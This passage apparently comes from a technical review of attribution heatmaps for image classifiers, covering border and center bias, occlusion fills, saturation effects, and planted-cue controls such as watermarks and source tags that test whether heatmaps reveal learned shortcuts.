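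Chew and colleagues' results seem to conflict with *When Random Saliency Looks Trained*, which reports that central bias is largely absent from the heatmaps of vision transformers. Other relocation tests also suggest that transformers handle the border comparatively well. For *SI-Score*, Yung, Romijnders and colleagues (2021) pasted 614 objects onto 867 backgrounds at 441 grid positions, with each object covering 20% of the image. Vision transformers kept more of their best-position accuracy near the edges than ResNets with similar ImageNet accuracy did. CLIP was slightly less sensitive to position than an ordinary ResNet-50.

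Objects at the edge of Yung and colleagues' grid were partly cut off, by up to three quarters in the corners. The cuts were the same for all networks, so the comparison is still informative, but it may partly reflect how well each network recognises incomplete objects. *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) used the same kind of images and found that networks became less sensitive to position as their pre-training dataset grew, with the largest gains in the outer regions.

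The studies most likely conflict because they measured different things. The heatmaps show how influence on the output is spread over the pixels, and the finding about transformers concerns the bias an architecture produces by itself. The furniture test measures whether a trained model includes an off-centre object in its answer when a central one competes with it.

A small difference in influence can become a large difference in accuracy. Suppose a pot adds 1.0 to the score for "a pot and a chair" when it is in the centre and 0.9 when it is off-centre. The two heatmaps would look almost the same. But if the model chooses this caption over "a chair" only when the pot adds at least 0.95, it will always be right in the first case and always wrong in the second. The much smaller gap for single objects fits this explanation, as does Yung and colleagues' result for CLIP, since their images also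 had only one main object.

Training can also create a bias that the architecture lacks. Vision transformers usually add a learned list of numbers to each patch token to mark its position. Before training, these numbers don't favour the centre, but a model that learns from captions about central objects could come to rely on them. Transformers can be sensitive to position. In *Alias-Free ViT*, Michaeli and Soudry (2025) applied random wrap-around shifts to ImageNet photographs and found that the smaller of two transformers changed its answer for 16.3% of them and the larger for 8.6%.

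To test this explanation directly, one could compute heatmaps for the pot at both positions, with and without the chair, in a trained CLIP model and an untrained copy. If moving the pot off-centre reduced its contribution only in the trained model, the bias would come from training. If the move reduced it only when the chair was present, competition between the objects would be the main cause. The Center-Shift Index could help with the first comparison, but a test with a single object could miss any competition between objects.

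## Hiding the border and planting a known cue there

We can't tell from a dark border in a heatmap whether the border holds information about the class or whether the network uses that information. We can test the first by training a new network on images with the centre hidden, and the second by replacing the border in test images and measuring how much the existing network's class score changes.

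### Training a fresh network on the border alone

The training images keep only the border band:

1. Crop, resize and flip each image as usual, then cover the inner 80% of its width and height with grey. Covering it before the crop would let the crop move the grey area.
2. Train a new network with the same architecture on these images and test it on images covered in the same way.
3. Train another network on a central square whose sides are 60% of the image's width, which has the same area as the border band (36%).

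If the border-only network scores well above chance, the border holds class information. The other network's accuracy shows how much class information an equal area in the middle holds. Large objects reach into the border band, so accuracy is worth computing separately for images where the object's bounding box lies outside the band.

A low score is harder to interpret because the new network has the same zero padding as the old one, and the padding may prevent it from learning what the border contains. Placing each image on a larger grey canvas moves the border band away from the padding. If accuracy then rises, the information was present and the architecture had kept the network from learning it.

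The mask must be the same for every image, because a mask that depends on the image can reveal the class. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) trained a ResNet-18 only on the outlines of masks made from heatmaps and found that the outlines contained a lot of class information. *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024) proves that masks chosen independently of the image and the label cannot leak class information, so a fixed frame cannot leak it either.

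The pixel subsets of Carter and colleagues do not, because they chose the pixels separately for each image. The 71.4% accuracy of their new Inception v3 networks is also less striking than it seems, because networks trained on a random 10% of the pixels reached 64.5%. Most of that accuracy therefore doesn't depend on which pixels are chosen, at the border or anywhere else.

### Replacing the border at test time

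The same experiment shows why hiding pixels from an existing network can mislead. The original Inception v3 classified 77.2% of the complete validation images correctly, but only 0.75% when zeros replaced a random 90% of the pixels. Since a network trained on such images reached 64.5%, most of the drop must have come from the unfamiliar input, not lost information. A grey frame is a milder change, but it can also lower the score simply because the training images had no such frame.

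The usual fills have different weaknesses:

| Fill | What it removes | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Grey | All of the border's content | The frame is unfamiliar, has a sharp inner edge and may resemble a real cue. |
| Blur | Fine detail | Colours survive, so a cue such as blue sky stays in place. |
| Another image's border | The original content | It adds a seam and evidence for the other image's class. |

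A fill can also raise a score. Lapuschkin and colleagues tested this on the network that recognised aeroplanes partly by the plain blue filling at the edges of photographs that had been made square. They compared six ways of making a photograph square: repeating its outermost pixels, mirroring its content, cropping it, and adding sky blue, a random colour or random noise. On aeroplane photographs, noise lowered the aeroplane score the most. The loss of the blue, the unfamiliarity of the noise, or both could explain that drop.

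The photographs without an aeroplane are better evidence, because filling their edges with a suitable plain colour raised the aeroplane score, and unfamiliarity alone would be unlikely to favour that class. Filling the top and bottom had a stronger effect than filling the sides, which matches where the heatmaps were bright.

*Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) describes another fill, noisy linear interpolation, which estimates the missing pixels from their neighbours and adds noise to hide the outline of the mask. It suits scattered pixels better than a frame, because a frame has neighbours only on its inner side and the fill would mostly smear their colours outwards.

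The best way to hide the border is probably to replace it with borders from other images, once from images of the same class and once from images of other classes. Both replacements create a seam and an unfamiliar combination of border and centre, so the difference between their scores mainly measures the class information that the network takes from the border.

### An informative border that the network does not use

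Suppose a classifier sorts images into ten equally common classes with 90% accuracy (all numbers here are invented). A new network trained only on the image borders reaches 45%, far above the 10% expected from guessing, so the borders contain information about the class.

The original network's average score for the correct class is 12.0. It drops to 11.6 when the border is replaced with one from the same class, and to 11.5 when the new border is from another class. The replacement itself therefore accounts for 0.4 points of the drop, and the class information in the border for only 0.1. The border is informative, but the network hardly uses it when the rest of the image is visible.

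The last condition matters, because the network might still use the border as a backup. Hiding the centre as well distinguishes the two cases:

| | Accuracy if the network ignores the border | Accuracy if the border is a backup |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 90% | 90% |
| Border hidden | 89% | 89% |
| Centre hidden | 11% | 40% |
| Both hidden | 10% | 10% |

An accuracy of 40% with the centre hidden would show that the network can use the border. An accuracy of 11% would be less conclusive, because the large grey area in the middle could itself stop the network from using evidence it would otherwise recognise.

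### Why a pixel with no attribution can still matter

A backup cue is one reason why a heatmap can be dark over pixels that matter. Take a network whose output depends on an object cue o and a border cue b. If the output is min(1, o + b) and both cues equal 1, either is enough for the full output, which has levelled off, or saturated. If the output is max(o, b), with o = 1 and b = 0.9, only the stronger cue counts. The methods divide the credit as follows, with a baseline of zero:

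| | min(1, o + b): object | min(1, o + b): border | max(o, b): object | max(o, b): border |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Occlusion of one cue | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |

Integrated gradients solves the problem when the output saturates, but not when the output is the maximum of the two cues, because the object is the stronger cue all the way from the baseline to the image. All three methods then give the border zero, although the border would keep the output at 0.9 if the object were removed. Detecting this requires hiding each cue separately and then both together.

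Saturation can also occur in the final softmax. In a two-class network, if the correct class leads by 10 points before the softmax, its probability is 99.995%. If hiding the border reduces the lead to 7 points, the probability is still 99.91%. An occlusion map based on probabilities would show almost nothing, even though the border supplied 30% of the lead, so the scores before the softmax are a better measure.

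Redundancy seems to be common in real photographs. When Carter and colleagues removed pixels from ImageNet images step by step, the most salient pixels were often among the first removed, and the network remained confident without them. Different networks also rely on different pixels. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 classified 94.8% of the images correctly from the 5% of pixels selected for it, but a second ResNet-18, trained in the same way, classified only 25.8% correctly from those pixels.

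### Cases in which the border carried the decision

The source tag on the PASCAL VOC horse photographs is the clearest case, because Lapuschkin and colleagues both removed the tag and added it. When they added it to a picture of a sports car on a meadow and changed nothing else, the Fisher vector classifier labelled the picture as a horse.

Chest radiographs have similar marks. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained networks to detect COVID-19, using the same approach as several published systems. The 408 positive radiographs came from figures in publications and other online sources, while the negative ones, more than 112,000, came from a single American hospital. Any systematic difference between the sources could therefore serve as a cue. The networks lost half their predictive performance on radiographs from other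 hospitals.

The heatmaps often highlighted laterality markers, the letters or symbols that identify the left or right side of the body and usually sit near the edge of the image. DeGrave and colleagues swapped these markers between positive and negative radiographs. A marker typical of the positive images raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and one typical of the negative images lowered them. Swapping random patches of the same size had a significantly smaller effect, so pasting something into the image did not fully explain the change.

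The heatmaps also highlighted the image edges and the shoulders. Moving the collarbone region to the top border raised the predicted odds, which suggests that the networks used the patient's position in the frame. DeGrave and colleagues cite an earlier study in which networks learned to detect pneumonia from differences in the text on radiographs.

*Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* also found that gradient maps highlighted annotations and medical devices, but described this only as a possible sign of shortcuts. That caution is right because the study did not swap or remove these items.

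The border pixels that Carter and colleagues found sufficient on ImageNet often lay outside the object, for example on the plate and table around a pizza. They are weaker evidence because their location may partly reflect the search method. To make the search fast enough for these large images, Carter and colleagues used gradients to choose which pixels to remove, 100 at a time.

A gradient-based search also produced maps weighted toward the image borders on CIFAR-10. The slower search, which tests each pixel separately, selected mostly central pixels for a ResNet-20 once it broke ties at random.

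### Planting a mark as a positive control

In all these cases, researchers had to discover the cue, but we can also plant a known one as a positive control. We add a small mark to one corner of the training images of a single class, after cropping so that it stays in the corner, and train a copy of the network. Then we check that the network relies on the mark, by removing it or adding it to images of other classes, and compute the heatmaps. If the corner stays dark although the network relies on the mark, the attribution method can miss evidence there, so a dark corner in the original network's heatmaps is only weak evidence that the network ignores that corner.

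Schaaf, de Mitri and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Measuring Bias in Image Classification*, ran a similar control with a ball instead of a corner mark. They added the ball at a random position to every cat photograph, without covering the cat, and trained two networks to tell cats from dogs. Both networks learned to use the ball. EfficientNet correctly classified 99% of the test images with balls but only 74% of those without. For MobileNet, the figures were 97% and 80%.

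About 5% to 10% of the attribution fell on the ball in networks trained without balls, compared with 30% to 80% in networks trained with them, depending on the network and the method. The increase was significant for Grad-CAM, Score-CAM, integrated gradients and relevance propagation. This is good evidence that heatmaps can reveal a strong shortcut, although the experiment didn't test a mark in a corner.

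Since every cat came with a ball, the absence of a ball was evidence for "dog", and a heatmap cannot highlight an absent ball. In the dog photographs, the heatmaps of these networks still highlighted the dog. But when Schaaf and colleagues overwrote the most highlighted regions with random values, EfficientNet's output for "dog" dropped by an average of 0.01 or less, compared with 0.18 to 0.36 for the version trained without balls.

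However, that version showed similarly small drops for cats, so a two-class network may default to one class when evidence is missing. An empty corner can still affect the output of a network that has learned to rely on a mark there.

### When heatmaps highlight marks the network never learned

A positive control also needs a comparison with networks for which the mark does not predict the class. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues made this comparison in *Feature salience* (February 2026), using 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs. They placed a light, translucent watermark at the top centre of some images and trained small convolutional networks in three settings. In the confounded setting, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had the watermark. In the balanced setting, half of each class had it, and in the baseline setting, no image did.

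They tested every network on all three kinds of images. The table gives the AUC in percent, which here is the probability that a network ranks a random dog photograph as more dog-like than a random cat photograph:

| Training setting | Confounded test images | Balanced test images | Test images without marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 92.3 | 79.0 | 86.3 |
| Balanced | 88.7 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
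| Baseline | 84.7 | 87.1 | 89.8 |

The first row shows that the confounded networks relied on the mark, since their performance fell sharply when it no longer indicated the class. The balanced networks performed about equally well on all three sets.

Clark and colleagues then divided the average absolute attribution of the mark's pixels by the average over the whole image. This is the same calculation as the border ratio, applied to the mark. These are the ratios for cat photographs with the mark:

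| Method | Confounded | Balanced | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 1.89 | 1.72 | 2.44 |
| Relevance propagation, ε rule | 1.97 | 1.76 | 2.32 |
| Relevance propagation, αβ rule | 2.11 | 1.77 | 3.18 |
| Deconvolution | 1.38 | 1.36 | 1.82 |
| Edge filter, no network | 1.79 | 1.79 | 1.79 |

Without the mark, the same pixels had ratios between 0.99 and 1.24. The heatmaps highlighted the mark in every setting, and most strongly for networks that had never seen it in training. The presence of the mark in a test image explained 45% to 67% of the variance in the ratio, depending on the method, while whether the mark had been confounded or balanced in training explained at most 3%. Marks at random positions gave similar results.

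Clark and colleagues conclude that the maps mostly reflect how conspicuous a feature is, not what the network has learned. This is a serious problem for anyone looking for learned shortcuts, but the maps may still accurately show what affects the output. The baseline networks scored 87.1 on the balanced images and 84.7 on the confounded ones, although half of the images in both sets had the mark. The most likely explanation is that the mark pushed the output towards "cat". If so, a map that highlights the mark may be correct, even though the network never learned anything about watermarks.

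The attribution results are harder to explain for the balanced networks, because the mark had a ratio of about 1.7 even though it hardly affected their performance. Clark and colleagues acknowledge that these networks may have used the mark's pixels to subtract its effect from the picture underneath. The positive and negative contributions would then largely cancel in the output, but taking absolute values makes them add up. Also reporting the signed sum over the mark would help test this.

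Schaaf and colleagues' results look opposite partly because they measured something different: the ball's share of the attribution, not divided by its area. If the ball's box covered 4% of the image, a share of 5% to 10% would be a ratio of 1.25 to 2.5, so their networks without the shortcut may have highlighted the ball too. The two studies' results still differ in how much the attribution increases when the network learns the cue. The ball was a stronger cue than the watermark because it was in every cat photograph and no dog photograph. Schaaf and colleagues' networks had also been pretrained on ImageNet, while Clark and colleagues tested only one small architecture, trained from scratch, so their 3% may not apply to other networks.

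Still, a bright mark in a heatmap is not enough to show that a classifier relies on a shortcut. *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020) found high relevance on the source tag of a horse photograph for a VGG-16 and took this to confirm that the network relied on the tag. Given the watermark study, that conclusion would need a test with the tag removed. Lapuschkin and colleagues' finding about the Fisher vector classifier is safer because they tested it by removing and adding the tag.

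The most important result for dark borders comes from repeating the watermark experiment with inverted colour values, so that 0 stood for white and 1 for black. The confounded networks relied on the mark as much as before, with an AUC of 92.2 on confounded images and 78.2 on balanced ones. But integrated gradients and relevance propagation with the ε rule now gave the marked area less attribution than the same area without the mark. The light mark's pixel values were now close to zero, and integrated gradients gives little attribution to pixels near a baseline of zeros. Deconvolution and the αβ rule still highlighted the mark.

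The same cue can therefore look important or unimportant depending on how the program encodes brightness, even when the network relies on it. A planted-cue control should include both light and dark marks, because a method that reveals only one of them could miss the other in a dark border.
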